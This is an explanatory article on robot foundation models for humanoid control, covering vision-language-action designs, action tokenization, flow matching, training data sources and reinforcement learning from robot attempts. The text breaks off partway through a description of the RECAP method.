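# Robot foundation models for humanoid control and their dual-use implications

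## What a robot foundation model is

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns a robot's sensor data and a written or spoken instruction into movement. It can serve many tasks and more than one kind of robot. The name comes from language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train one network on broad data and then adapt it to particular jobs, instead of building a new system for each. Companies often call the result a "robot brain". Much of the current interest is in humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, because people have designed the physical world around that shape, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Because the models can serve so many tasks, they are also dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes.

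By contrast, most robots are either pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive sequences, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models. Engineers write a pre-programmed robot's controller by hand, while a person steers a teleoperated robot remotely. For a robot with both legs and arms, engineers traditionally wrote one controller for walking and another for handling objects, then joined the two with a fixed script: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. The American humanoid maker Figure calls these handoffs slow and brittle. Its *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a small trained network replaced 109,504 lines of the company's hand-written code for balance and coordination.

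Machine learning removed much of the need to program robots by hand, but the resulting systems were still narrow. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman et al., 2023) points out that robotics researchers conventionally trained a separate model for every application, every robot and even every environment. A network that had learned to open drawers in one laboratory was of little use in another. The foundation-model approach pools the data from all those separate efforts and trains one model on it.

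### Policies, observations and actions

The function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next is its policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write it in the usual notation:

π(A_t | o_t), where o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t] and A_t = [a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)]

Here π is the policy and t is the present moment. The observation o_t consists of images I_t from one or more cameras, instructions ℓ_t in ordinary language, and the proprioceptive state q_t, which describes the robot's body, chiefly the position of each joint. The action a_t is a single motor command, and A_t is an action chunk, a run of H commands that the network predicts at once. The vertical bar means "given". The policy assigns probabilities to possible chunks because there are usually several good ways to reach for a cup.

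Chunks help because large networks are slow and motors need frequent commands. A robot's control rate is the number of commands it receives per second, measured in hertz (Hz). According to figures Kadam and Parsa collected, GR00T N1, a humanoid model from the chip company NVIDIA, needs about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 commands. The robot carries out those commands at 120 Hz, so one chunk lasts about 133 milliseconds, which is long enough to compute the next one.

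The symbol a_t means something different on every robot because each has its own embodiment, which is its particular body, with its joints, sensors and hands. Seven numbers are enough to command a simple arm with a two-fingered gripper, but Figure's *Helix*, the company's first model of this kind, from February 2025, uses 35 to command a humanoid upper body.

Policies learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by teleoperation, while the robot records its images and the commands it receives. Each recording, from instruction to finish, is called an episode. Training then adjusts the network to give high probability to the commands the person chose, by minimising the sum of −log π(a_t | o_t) over every recorded step. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated version of it attempts the task without demonstrations, a reward scores the attempts, and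 training makes the better-scoring actions more likely.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Figure built the larger of the first Helix's two parts on another developer's open-weight model, which has 7 billion parameters.

### RT-1 and Open X-Embodiment

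Two projects led by Google researchers supplied the early evidence that pooling robot data works. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from one company. Over 17 months, the researchers used 13 wheeled, one-armed robots in office kitchens to record about 130,000 episodes covering more than 700 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". The network was small, at 35 million parameters, and issued three commands a second. It learned only by imitating successful episodes.

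In tests, the robots carried out 97% of the instructions in the training data and 76% of 21 new ones. The new instructions only recombined familiar actions and objects. For example, the robots had practised picking things up and had handled apples, but the training data did not show them picking up an apple. With unfamiliar kitchens and counter surfaces, the success rate was 59%.

A side experiment bears more directly on the idea of one model for many bodies. Brohan and colleagues also trained their model on 209,000 episodes of a Kuka industrial arm grasping objects from a bin. Their own robot's success on a bin-picking test rose from 22% to 39%, while its kitchen score fell from 92% to 90%. Training on the Kuka data alone gave 0%, so the data helped only when combined with data from their own robot.

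To try this across a whole research field, O'Neill and colleagues converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format. The combined dataset has more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments, including single arms, two-armed robots and quadrupeds. Their experiments used the portion ready at the time, which came from nine kinds of robot arm. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, RT-1 retrained on the pooled data beat the laboratory's own model in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50% higher.

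Pooling data from different robots could hurt performance on a robot that already had plenty of its own. On Google's robot, RT-1 scored 73% when retrained on the pooled data, compared with 92% when trained on that robot's data alone. A far larger model, with 55 billion parameters, scored 91% after training on pooled data, so RT-1 was probably too small to learn well from the larger mix.

The most convincing result concerns skills that a cheaper arm, the WidowX, had practised but Google's robot had not. The large model managed 27% of these when its only robot data came from Google's machine, and 76% after training on the pooled data. The figure fell to 43% when the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset, so most of the gain had evidently come from that robot. Using a skill learned on one robot's body to control another is called cross-embodiment transfer. O'Neill and colleagues did not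 test robots that were absent from the training data, or robots with very different sensors and motors, so their study does not support the stronger claim that one model can control any robot.

### Three things called a robot brain

People use "robot brain" for three different pieces of software, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

One is a planner, which outputs text. Google's PaLM-E (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) has 562 billion parameters and accepts images and text, but it cannot move anything itself. Given "I spilled my drink, can you bring me something to clean it up?", a planner lists steps: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user, put it down. Separate policies control the robot's movements, and a plan succeeds only if it consists of skills those policies already have. Google DeepMind's current planner also outputs only text, though its model card, *Gemini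 Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call it a "high-level brain" that hands execution to another model. They tested it giving instructions to a policy on a real robot, a policy in simulation and a human teleoperator, and it can work with all three.

The second is a policy in the formula's sense, and it outputs motor commands. The most common kind today is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers make one by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions.

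The third is a whole-body controller, a fast policy that moves the legs, waist and arms together so that a humanoid stays upright while it works. It can be very small; Figure's has 10 million parameters, about 700 times fewer than the language-and-vision part of the first Helix.

When a planner sits above a policy, the formula splits into two factors. Kadam and Parsa write it as

π(A_t | o_(0:t)) = π_low(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t) · π_high(z_t | I_(0:t), ℓ_t)

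where the subscript 0:t means everything up to now and z_t is whatever passes from the upper level to the lower, for instance a short written step. The instruction ℓ_t appears only in the upper factor and the joint state q_t only in the lower one. The part that moves the arm never receives the user's sentence, and the part that receives the sentence has no information about the elbow.

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to fetch a red box from a shelf. Google DeepMind has shown something close to this. Parada describes a humanoid called Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a green bin on a bottom shelf, though she concedes its movements still need to be faster. In a robot with all three layers, the work of fetching the box divides roughly as follows.

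| Layer | Receives | Emits | Times per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The instruction, camera images, the steps done so far | "Walk to the shelf", then "pick up the red box", and so on | About 1 to 9 |
| Policy | The current step, camera images, touch, joint positions | Target positions for the joints, fingers included | About 200 |
| Whole-body controller | Those targets, measured joint positions, the motion of the body | Commands to each motor | About 1,000 |

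The planner's rate ranges from one step per second in PaLM-E to 7 to 9 Hz in the upper layer of the first Helix. The two faster rates come from Helix 02. The layers are slightly less distinct in real systems than in the table. In Figure's design, the upper layer passes down a list of numbers instead of a sentence, and Figure counts all three layers as one system.

Each layer responds to different problems. If the box slides back as the fingers touch it, the policy, which issues new targets every five milliseconds, can redirect the hand without a new plan. As the box comes off the shelf, its weight pulls the robot forward, and the whole-body controller shifts the hips and ankles to compensate. That controller receives no camera images or instructions, so it would respond the same way to a blue box of the same weight. If the box falls to the floor, the planner has to replace "carry the box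 to the user" with "pick the box up from the floor".

### Borderline cases

A dancing humanoid usually falls outside the definition. According to Figure, nearly all the humanoids that jump, dance or do yoga in public have limited ability to respond to new instructions, and most replay motions that engineers planned in advance. In terms of the formula, the command depends on the time t and hardly at all on the images or the instruction. A learned whole-body controller may still be correcting the robot's footing, and companies use the term "foundation model" loosely for such controllers. Figure calls its own balance layer a foundation model because it learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement and covers walking, crouching and reaching. "Whole-body controller" is a clearer name because the layer, despite its broad training, cannot find a red box.

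In a teleoperated humanoid, a person acts as the policy, receiving camera images and sending back commands, so the robot may need no AI beyond help with balance. Stanford University counts teleoperated surgical robots among the robots that use no AI. On video, teleoperated and autonomous humanoids can look identical, which is why Figure states that its Helix 02 clips are "fully autonomous, not teleoperated". Even a clip of an autonomous robot is little evidence of reliability. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on Helix 02's error rate or on how many attempts the footage took.

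A chatbot that calls fixed robot routines is harder to classify. Hansen and Xu connected Gemini Robotics ER 2 to Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which fetched a popcorn snack on request. The model chose which ready-made functions to call, and in what order, to navigate and move the arm. Such a system has a general planner but no general policy, so it cannot do a task that needs a movement outside those functions, however good the plan.

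Google's newest general models are hard to classify this way. Kadam and Parsa report that Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Like a planner, they output text, but the text is a program that can produce movements nobody prepared. They probably count as robot foundation models if the test is whether one large model can control many tasks, but they are not VLAs, because they do not output motor commands directly. Google has not published the method behind either model, so it is unclear how much of the movement comes from the generated code and how much from lower-level routines.

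## How images and instructions become motor commands

The more common design, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, skips the program and outputs motor commands directly. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, the successor to RT-1. Its developers began with a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Such a model already connects the word "sponge" with what a sponge looks like, and robot recordings are too scarce to teach that for every household object. But it has no way to move a motor, and according to Kadam and Parsa, how to add one is the most actively explored question in VLA design.

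### From pixels to tokens

OpenVLA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, is the simplest to follow. Like other language models it works on tokens, small units of input or output that the network represents as long lists of numbers. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes four steps between the camera and the motors:

1. An image encoder with 600 million parameters divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches and computes a list of numbers for each. It combines two existing networks, one better at recognising what things are and the other at locating them.
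2. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model, Llama 2, processes the patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence. In every layer, each token draws information from the tokens most relevant to it, an operation called attention. The word "cup" can thereby pick up the cup's position from the patches that show it.
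4. The model outputs tokens that stand for a motor command, and ordinary software converts them back into numbers for the robot.

Training adjusts this whole chain. Builders of vision-language models often freeze the image encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, but OpenVLA worked well only when its developers retrained it. They suspect that an encoder trained on web pictures misses fine spatial detail that a gripper needs. Increasing the image resolution to 384 × 384 pixels tripled the training time but did not improve the robot's success rate.

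### Commands as words

The simplest way to get commands out of a language model is to treat them as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents each command as eight whole numbers. Three shift the robot's hand, three rotate it, one sets the gripper and one ends the episode. Each continuous quantity has its range divided into 256 equal bins, and the command gives the bin's number. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide.

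The method needs no new network parts. One of the two models the developers adapted already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and in the other they reassigned the 256 least used tokens to represent actions. Training then works the same way as it does for text, so the developers could mix robot recordings with questions about web images. While the robot is working, the software lets the model output only action tokens, so it cannot reply to "pick up the can" with a sentence.

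OpenVLA uses the same scheme with seven numbers per command, but its bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training commands. Otherwise, a few extreme values would stretch the range and make every bin wider.

This approach is slow because a language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on Google's AI chips in a data centre and managed one to three commands a second. A 5-billion-parameter version reached about five. OpenVLA manages about six commands, or 42 tokens, a second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

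*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) controls dexterous robots, including one with two arms on a wheeled base. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, and the base adds two values, so each command has 16 values. At 50 commands a second, encoding these values as bins would require 16 × 50 = 800 tokens a second, about 19 times OpenVLA's output.

Bins also make fast movements hard to learn, so faster chips would solve only part of the problem. At 50 commands a second, a joint barely moves between commands, so a network can score well in training by repeating the previous token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a toy task in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. When the number of samples per curve was raised from 25 to 800, with the curves unchanged, the error climbed steeply until the network copied its first value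 along the whole line. On real robots, policies trained with bins made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding a T-shirt at 50.

### Compressing the commands

Pertsch and colleagues' remedy, also called FAST, compresses each chunk before the language model learns from it. For every joint, it uses the discrete cosine transform, as the JPEG image format does, to rewrite one second of commands as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. A joint that holds still for a second would take 50 identical bin tokens, but only one wave with a nonzero size. FAST next multiplies the sizes by 10 and rounds them, which turns most of the fast, faint waves into zeros. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to merge common letter sequences into single tokens, then merges common runs of numbers. Reversing these steps recovers the commands with a small rounding error.

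The two-armed shirt-folding robot receives 50 commands a second, each with 14 values, and FAST cut the tokens needed for one second of movement from 700 to 53. FAST needed roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of movement, almost regardless of the control rate, so the count seems to depend on how complicated the movement is. A version of π0 trained with FAST learned to fold laundry as well as the original π0 with a fifth of the computing time.

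It was still slow, taking about 750 milliseconds to predict one second of movement. If the robot carries out the whole chunk, its last command is based on an image about 1.75 seconds old. A later method, *FASTer* (2025), replaces the cosine waves with a learned compression scheme and predicts tokens in blocks to save time. Pertsch and colleagues had found that learned compression worked worse for fine, fast movements, so the better results reported for FASTer suggest that the details of the scheme matter more than whether it is learned.

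### Predicting the numbers directly

A more radical option is to drop tokens from the output. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave OpenVLA a set of empty placeholders, one for each value in the chunk, and had it fill them all in a single pass. They also replaced its final layer with a small network that outputs ordinary numbers. Training minimises the L1 loss, which is the average absolute difference between those numbers and the demonstrator's commands. This is regression, like fitting a line to points on a graph.

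The modified model, OpenVLA-OFT, produced commands 26 times as fast as the original. Its average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one arm, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. Part of the improvement came from predicting whole chunks of commands in one pass, and outputting continuous numbers added more. OpenVLA-OFT also folded clothes with a real two-armed robot at 25 commands a second.

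Regression has a well-known weakness, however, which appears when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose that half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. A network trained to minimise squared error looks for the x with the smallest average penalty:

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left (x = −1) and half on the right (x = +1). Squared error is lowest at x = 0, straight into the obstacle. The L1 loss that Kim and colleagues used is less harmful but doesn't rule out a collision, because its average penalty is exactly 1 for every x from −1 to +1. If 60% of the demonstrations go right, the L1 loss is lowest at +1, while squared error is lowest at 0.2, which probably still hits the obstacle. Dividing the range of x into bins avoids the problem because the network can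 assign half the probability to each side, and the software then picks one at random.

Kim and colleagues found that regression did as well as diffusion, even though diffusion, a slower method, is better at representing several possible actions. This is probably because they were adapting the model to narrow sets of tasks, with 500 demonstrations for every ten tasks, and such demonstrations seldom differ much in how they do a task. Data from many people and robots varies far more.

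### Flow matching

Flow matching keeps motor commands as continuous numbers and can handle situations where several actions would be good. The network learns to turn random noise step by step into a plausible action chunk. Black and colleagues at the American company Physical Intelligence used it for π0. Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in the most advanced systems.

For training, take a demonstrated command a and a random number ε, and mix them:

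x_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a position between 0 and 1, unrelated to time in the world. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated command. As τ increases, x_τ moves in a straight line at a constant velocity of a − ε. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observation o, and training minimises the squared error of its velocity estimate v:

‖v(x_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

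To produce a command, the software draws fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size δ in the direction that the network predicts:

x_(τ+δ) = x_τ + δ · v(x_τ, τ, o)

Suppose the right command is a = 0.3 and the noise is ε = −0.9. The velocity is 0.3 − (−0.9) = 1.2, so a step of 0.1 adds 0.12. The value goes from −0.90 to −0.78, then −0.66, and reaches 0.30 after ten steps. Black and colleagues print the target as ε − a, but their update rule requires a − ε. With the printed sign, this example would end at −2.1. The real model does this for every value in a chunk of 50 commands at once.

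In operation the network has no demonstrated command to aim for, so it has to estimate the velocity from the noisy value and the observation. In the obstacle example, the noise at τ = 0 carries no information about which side to take, and the best estimate points towards the middle, as in regression. If the value has reached 0.2 halfway through, it could be a mixture of +1 with noise of −0.6, or of −1 with noise of 1.4. Small noise values are more common than large ones, so the right-hand route is now about 69% likely and the estimated velocity points right. Each further step strengthens this tendency. A well-trained network therefore sends noise above zero to +1 and noise below zero to −1 and, unlike regression, almost never stops in between.

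π0 generates actions in ten steps, which would be slow if each step used the whole model. Its vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, therefore processes the images and the instruction once and stores the results. Only the action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters, runs at every step. On an RTX 4090, encoding three images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the observation takes 32 and the ten steps take 27, for a total of 73.

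The expert also has to control robots with different numbers of joints. Black and colleagues gave every command 18 slots, enough for their largest robot, and set the unused slots to zero for robots that needed fewer.

The next table lists the sizes and speeds of the main designs. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and chunk lengths.

| Model | Parameters | Output method | Time per prediction | Commands per prediction | Hardware |
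|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Bins | 330 to 1,000 ms | 1 | Cloud AI chips |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Bins | About 170 ms | 1 | RTX 4090 |
| π0 with FAST | 3 billion | Compressed tokens | About 750 ms | One second of movement | RTX 4090 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Regression | About 110 ms | 8 | A100 (data centre) |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | Flow matching | 73 ms | 50 | RTX 4090 |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | Flow matching | 64 ms | 16 | L40 (data centre) |

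Methods of producing actions are easier to compare on speed than on quality, because most models also differ in their data and underlying language model. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) lists four policies that share a 4-billion-parameter design and differ only in how they produce actions. On 24 simulated humanoid tasks, the FAST version succeeded 39.0% of the time, a π0-style flow-matching version 43.9%, regression 48.8% and a GR00T-style flow-matching version 54.8%. Dao and colleagues re-ran only the GR00T-style version, and they warn that scores on this benchmark can shift by several points when the graphics card changes. Even so, the 11-point gap between the two flow-matching versions suggests that the connection between the action expert and the language model matters at least as much as the output method.

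### One network, two networks or separate levels

In π0, the language model and the action expert form a single network with two sets of weights, and the expert attends to the language model's tokens in every layer. The image and word tokens cannot attend to the action tokens, so the software can store the language model's results and reuse them for all ten steps of action generation.

GR00T N1 has two networks. A vision-language model runs about ten times a second and passes its internal features to a faster action module, which uses flow matching to produce motor commands. NVIDIA trained the two together, so the features are whatever numbers proved useful in training, and a person cannot read them.

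The two networks can also run in different places. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, ran its large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. The whole loop took about 250 milliseconds, but the robot received 50 commands a second because each prediction covered several commands. Among the models for which Kadam and Parsa found hardware details, all the full-size ones ran on desktop or data-centre processors, and chips built into the robot ran only the small part of a split system.

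Hi Robot, from February 2025, separates the levels completely. Its upper model takes open-ended requests and spoken corrections and writes short instructions, which a separately trained π0 carries out. Kadam and Parsa list no size or speed for Hi Robot. They report that in MemER, a similar two-level system, the upper model runs about once a second and the lower one about twice a second.

An advantage of separate levels is that a person can read and replace the instructions passed between them. Black and colleagues did this with π0 on clearing a table, setting a table and bagging groceries. The robot did much better when a human expert supplied the intermediate steps, such as which object to pick up next, than when it received only the overall command. The gain was smaller when a vision-language model supplied the steps. A planner is useful only if the policy below it responds to language.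 A 470-million-parameter version without a pretrained language model gained nothing overall because it followed instructions poorly.

Words also leave out details. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. Their model can therefore receive a generated picture of the desired result along with the text. GR00T's numerical features could in principle carry such detail, but people cannot read them.

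### Protecting what the language model has learned

Adding an action expert can damage the language model it depends on. Training computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error, and passes them backwards through the network. A new expert starts with random weights, so its first gradients are close to meaningless, yet they still alter language model weights trained on enormous amounts of web data.

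Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, show the consequences for π0, their own company's model. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the robot ignored the command and grasped a piece of trash. Freezing the language model did not solve the problem. The frozen version scored 0% on folding shirts because the language model had learned nothing about robot movement.

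Their method, knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's gradients and gives the language model a separate lesson. The language model learns to predict FAST tokens, while the expert learns flow matching on the same demonstrations. Inside the attention layers, the information that reaches an action token is

P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

where b stands for the language model (the "backbone") and a for the action expert. V is the information that tokens offer, and P the weight that an action token gives to each source. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", leaves the numbers unchanged but prevents training signals from passing back through them. The same block applies to the numbers used to compute P_ab. The expert can thus read everything in the language model without changing any of it.

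After training, the robot uses only the expert, so it keeps π0's speed. Driess and colleagues report that π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score at clearing tables. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, but the faster learning more than offsets this. The improvement in the robots' success is less certain. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09. The researchers also acknowledge that their model still sometimes ignores instructions.

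Later results conflict with this diagnosis. NVIDIA froze the vision-language model in GR00T N1.5 and reported that a humanoid followed instructions 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for N1. Freezing evidently doesn't always ruin performance, but NVIDIA also changed the training data and other parts, and it unfroze the top four layers in the next version.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute the problem to the expert's random initialization and to imbalanced data. One recording contains hundreds of images and commands but only one instruction, so a new expert soon learns to act on the images and ignore the words. They first trained the expert on images and commands without language, then added instructions and trained everything together. In a simulated test with unfamiliar objects, this raised success from 56% to 84%, while also blocking the gradients gave 74%. The comparison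 is not quite fair to gradient blocking, since the blocked versions apparently left the language model untrained, without the token training that Driess and colleagues consider essential. It does show that a well-prepared expert can train jointly with a language model without doing obvious harm. Physical Intelligence still uses its own method of combining FAST tokens with blocked gradients in π0.7 (April 2026), which has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter expert.

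### Moving while the next chunk is computed

Even a fast model can make the robot pause between chunks of commands. In Black and colleagues' experiments, π0 predicted a chunk of 50 commands, the robot carried out 25 of them in half a second, and the model then predicted a new chunk from fresh images. If the robot waits for each prediction, it pauses for at least 73 milliseconds twice a second. With FAST, each pause would be ten times as long.

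Computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one removes the pause, but the new chunk may follow a different plan. If the arm has started to pass the obstacle on the left and the new chunk passes it on the right, the arm jerks at the changeover. Averaging the overlapping chunks does not fix this, because the average of the left and right paths runs into the obstacle. Black and colleagues tried a form of averaging and found that it made π0 worse, though they do not say why.

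Real-time chunking, a 2025 method that Kadam and Parsa describe, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a prediction takes 100 milliseconds and the robot runs at 50 commands a second. The robot will carry out the next five commands of the current chunk before the new chunk is ready, so the software fixes those five as the start of the new chunk. Flow matching then fills in the rest, guided by what remains of the old plan, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. This works because flow matching refines the whole chunk gradually, so the software can hold some values steady while the others adjust to them. The method needs no retraining and works with any policy based on diffusion or flow matching.

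The motion becomes smooth, but the robot does not react any sooner. If π0 starts a prediction every half second and each takes 73 milliseconds, a cup that starts slipping just after the camera captures an image will slip for almost 0.6 seconds before any command accounts for it.

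## What the models learn from

The models described so far learned mainly by copying recorded movements, and such recordings are scarce. A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone records motor commands except to train a robot. The usual way to record them is teleoperation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes this method as slow, costly and tied to hardware. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. One operator recording 2,000 hours a year without pauses between episodes would need five years to produce that much. Teleoperated recordings also tend to repeat the same few tasks in the same few places.

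Developers therefore combine several sources of training data. Most of the amounts below come from Kadam and Parsa. The figure for LingBot-VLA 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Robbyant, comes from *From Foundation to Application* (2026).

| Source | What it adds | What it lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated demonstrations | Images paired with the exact commands | Variety, and speed beyond the operator's own | π0: about 10,000 hours |
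| Other robots | More tasks and more places | Commands that fit the robot in use | LingBot-VLA 2.0: 50,000 hours from 20 robot configurations |
| Handheld grippers | Hand movements from almost anywhere | Joint positions, and the limits of a real arm | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: over 100,000 hours |
| Web images and text | The names and looks of objects | Any movement | π0.5: captions, questions and object locations |
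| First-person human video | Everyday skills in ordinary surroundings | Motor commands and forces | GR00T N1.7: 20,000 hours |
| Simulation | Exact commands at low cost | Fully realistic friction, cloth and liquids | GR00T N1: 780,000 recorded movements |
| The robot's own attempts | The mistakes that the robot really makes | A sign of which actions were good | π∗0.6: hundreds of attempts per task |

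Some developers also use artificial video or motion-capture recordings of people.

### Which data helps in an unfamiliar home

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured what several of these sources contribute. Their company, Physical Intelligence, had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots, the Open X-Embodiment collection and the web. The fixed arms were lighter, so staff could carry them to a wider range of homes. People also divided long tasks into steps such as "pick up the plate", and the model learned to predict the next step in words before predicting the movement.

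The researchers then retrained the model without one source at a time. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, with ten trials on each of four tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. Removing the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the results significantly worse, and removing both made them worse still.

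Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference in forty trials, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in so few. In other tests, the robot without web data was significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of object absent from the robot recordings, and at choosing the next step of a long task. Web data seems to help the model recognise things and plan more than it helps it move.

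Another experiment varied the number of homes in the wheeled robots' data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. At 104, the model did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms. But without all the other sources, even a model trained on data from the test rooms did much worse. The 400 hours were evidently enough only because the model had learned so much from those other sources.

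Black and colleagues also collected verbal demonstrations, in which an expert told the robot which step to do next and the robot's existing policy carried it out. These examples made up about 11% of the wheeled robots' step-prediction data, but performance fell significantly without them. The finished model did slightly better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

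### How different bodies share one model

Pooling data from many robots raises two problems, because commands differ in length and the same number can mean different things on different robots. The difference in length is easy to handle. π0 and π0.5 fill the unused slots with zeros, while Xiaomi's model leaves missing joints out of the error calculation.

Meaning is harder, because bending the elbow by 30 degrees moves a long arm's hand much further than a short arm's. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* avoids joint angles and describes where the hand should go relative to where it is now:

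a_(t+i) = (T_t)^(−1) · T̂_(t+i)

T_t is a matrix that holds the hand's current position and orientation, measured from the robot's base. T̂_(t+i) is the target i steps later, and multiplying it by the inverse of T_t expresses that target relative to the hand. For example, one robot's hand might point straight ahead and have to move from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of its base, while another's points left and has to move from 70 to 75 centimetres to the left of its base. Both movements are "5 centimetres forward" relative to the hand, even though they go in different directions relative to the base. Software on each robot can then work out the joint angles.

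Labels are another option. π0.5's prompt specifies whether the commands are joint angles or hand positions. According to Kadam and Parsa, X-VLA learns a numerical tag for each dataset and robot, and Qwen-VLA receives a text description of the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses a technique called Motion Transfer, but the company has not explained how it works.

Relative hand positions are not clearly better than joint angles when all the data comes from robots. Ai and colleagues compared the two on tasks that their older models had to carry over from one robot to another, and found no substantial difference. The main advantage of relative hand positions is probably that they work for recordings made without a robot, which have no joint angles to copy.

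### Data without robots

People recorded most of Xiaomi's data using handheld grippers and wearable cameras while doing tasks in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. The gripper's path gives the hand positions directly, so nobody had to operate a robot.

Labelling over 100,000 hours of recordings by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi cut them into clips of equal length and used a vision-language model to describe how the scene changed in each, which took about two weeks. A caption might be "the cup moves from the table to the shelf", whereas a user would say "put the cup on the shelf". A second training stage therefore taught the model to follow ordinary instructions, and also to control real robots. It used about 10,000 hours of data, more than 7,200 of them from Xiaomi's own robots.

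To measure what the handheld data added, the researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of it, then gave each the same second stage of training. They tested each version on four tasks from the second stage, including storing shoes and packing a bag, in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

| Handheld-gripper data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
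| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The shoe task went from 0% to 75%. These are large gains from data that contains no robots. But the experiment stopped at 20,000 hours because of the computing cost, so it did not test what the other 80,000 hours contribute.

Xiaomi also retrained the full model on four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, using 36 hours of demonstrations in total. The retrained model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of Xiaomi's model, which had already been trained on the company's own robots.

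Human video is even easier to collect, since a person only needs to wear a camera, but it contains no robot commands. Some developers track the person's hands and convert the motion into robot movements. Others train a network to compress the change between two video frames into a short code, called a "latent action". The model learns to predict these codes from video, and a small decoder later turns them into commands for a particular robot. GR00T N1.7 uses 20,000 hours of first-person video, twice the size of π0's entire robot dataset, and LingBot-VLA 2.0 adds 10,000 hours of such video to its robot data. These totals show that developers are investing in human video, but an hour of it is probably much less useful than an hour of robot data.

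### Learning from practice

A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6*. Small errors also build up until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covers. Their method, RECAP, adds reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. It works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator may take over partway through to correct a mistake.
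2. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. If success is likely, this is roughly minus the number of steps left.
3. Software uses these predictions to estimate how much better than expected each action turned out. This is the action's advantage.
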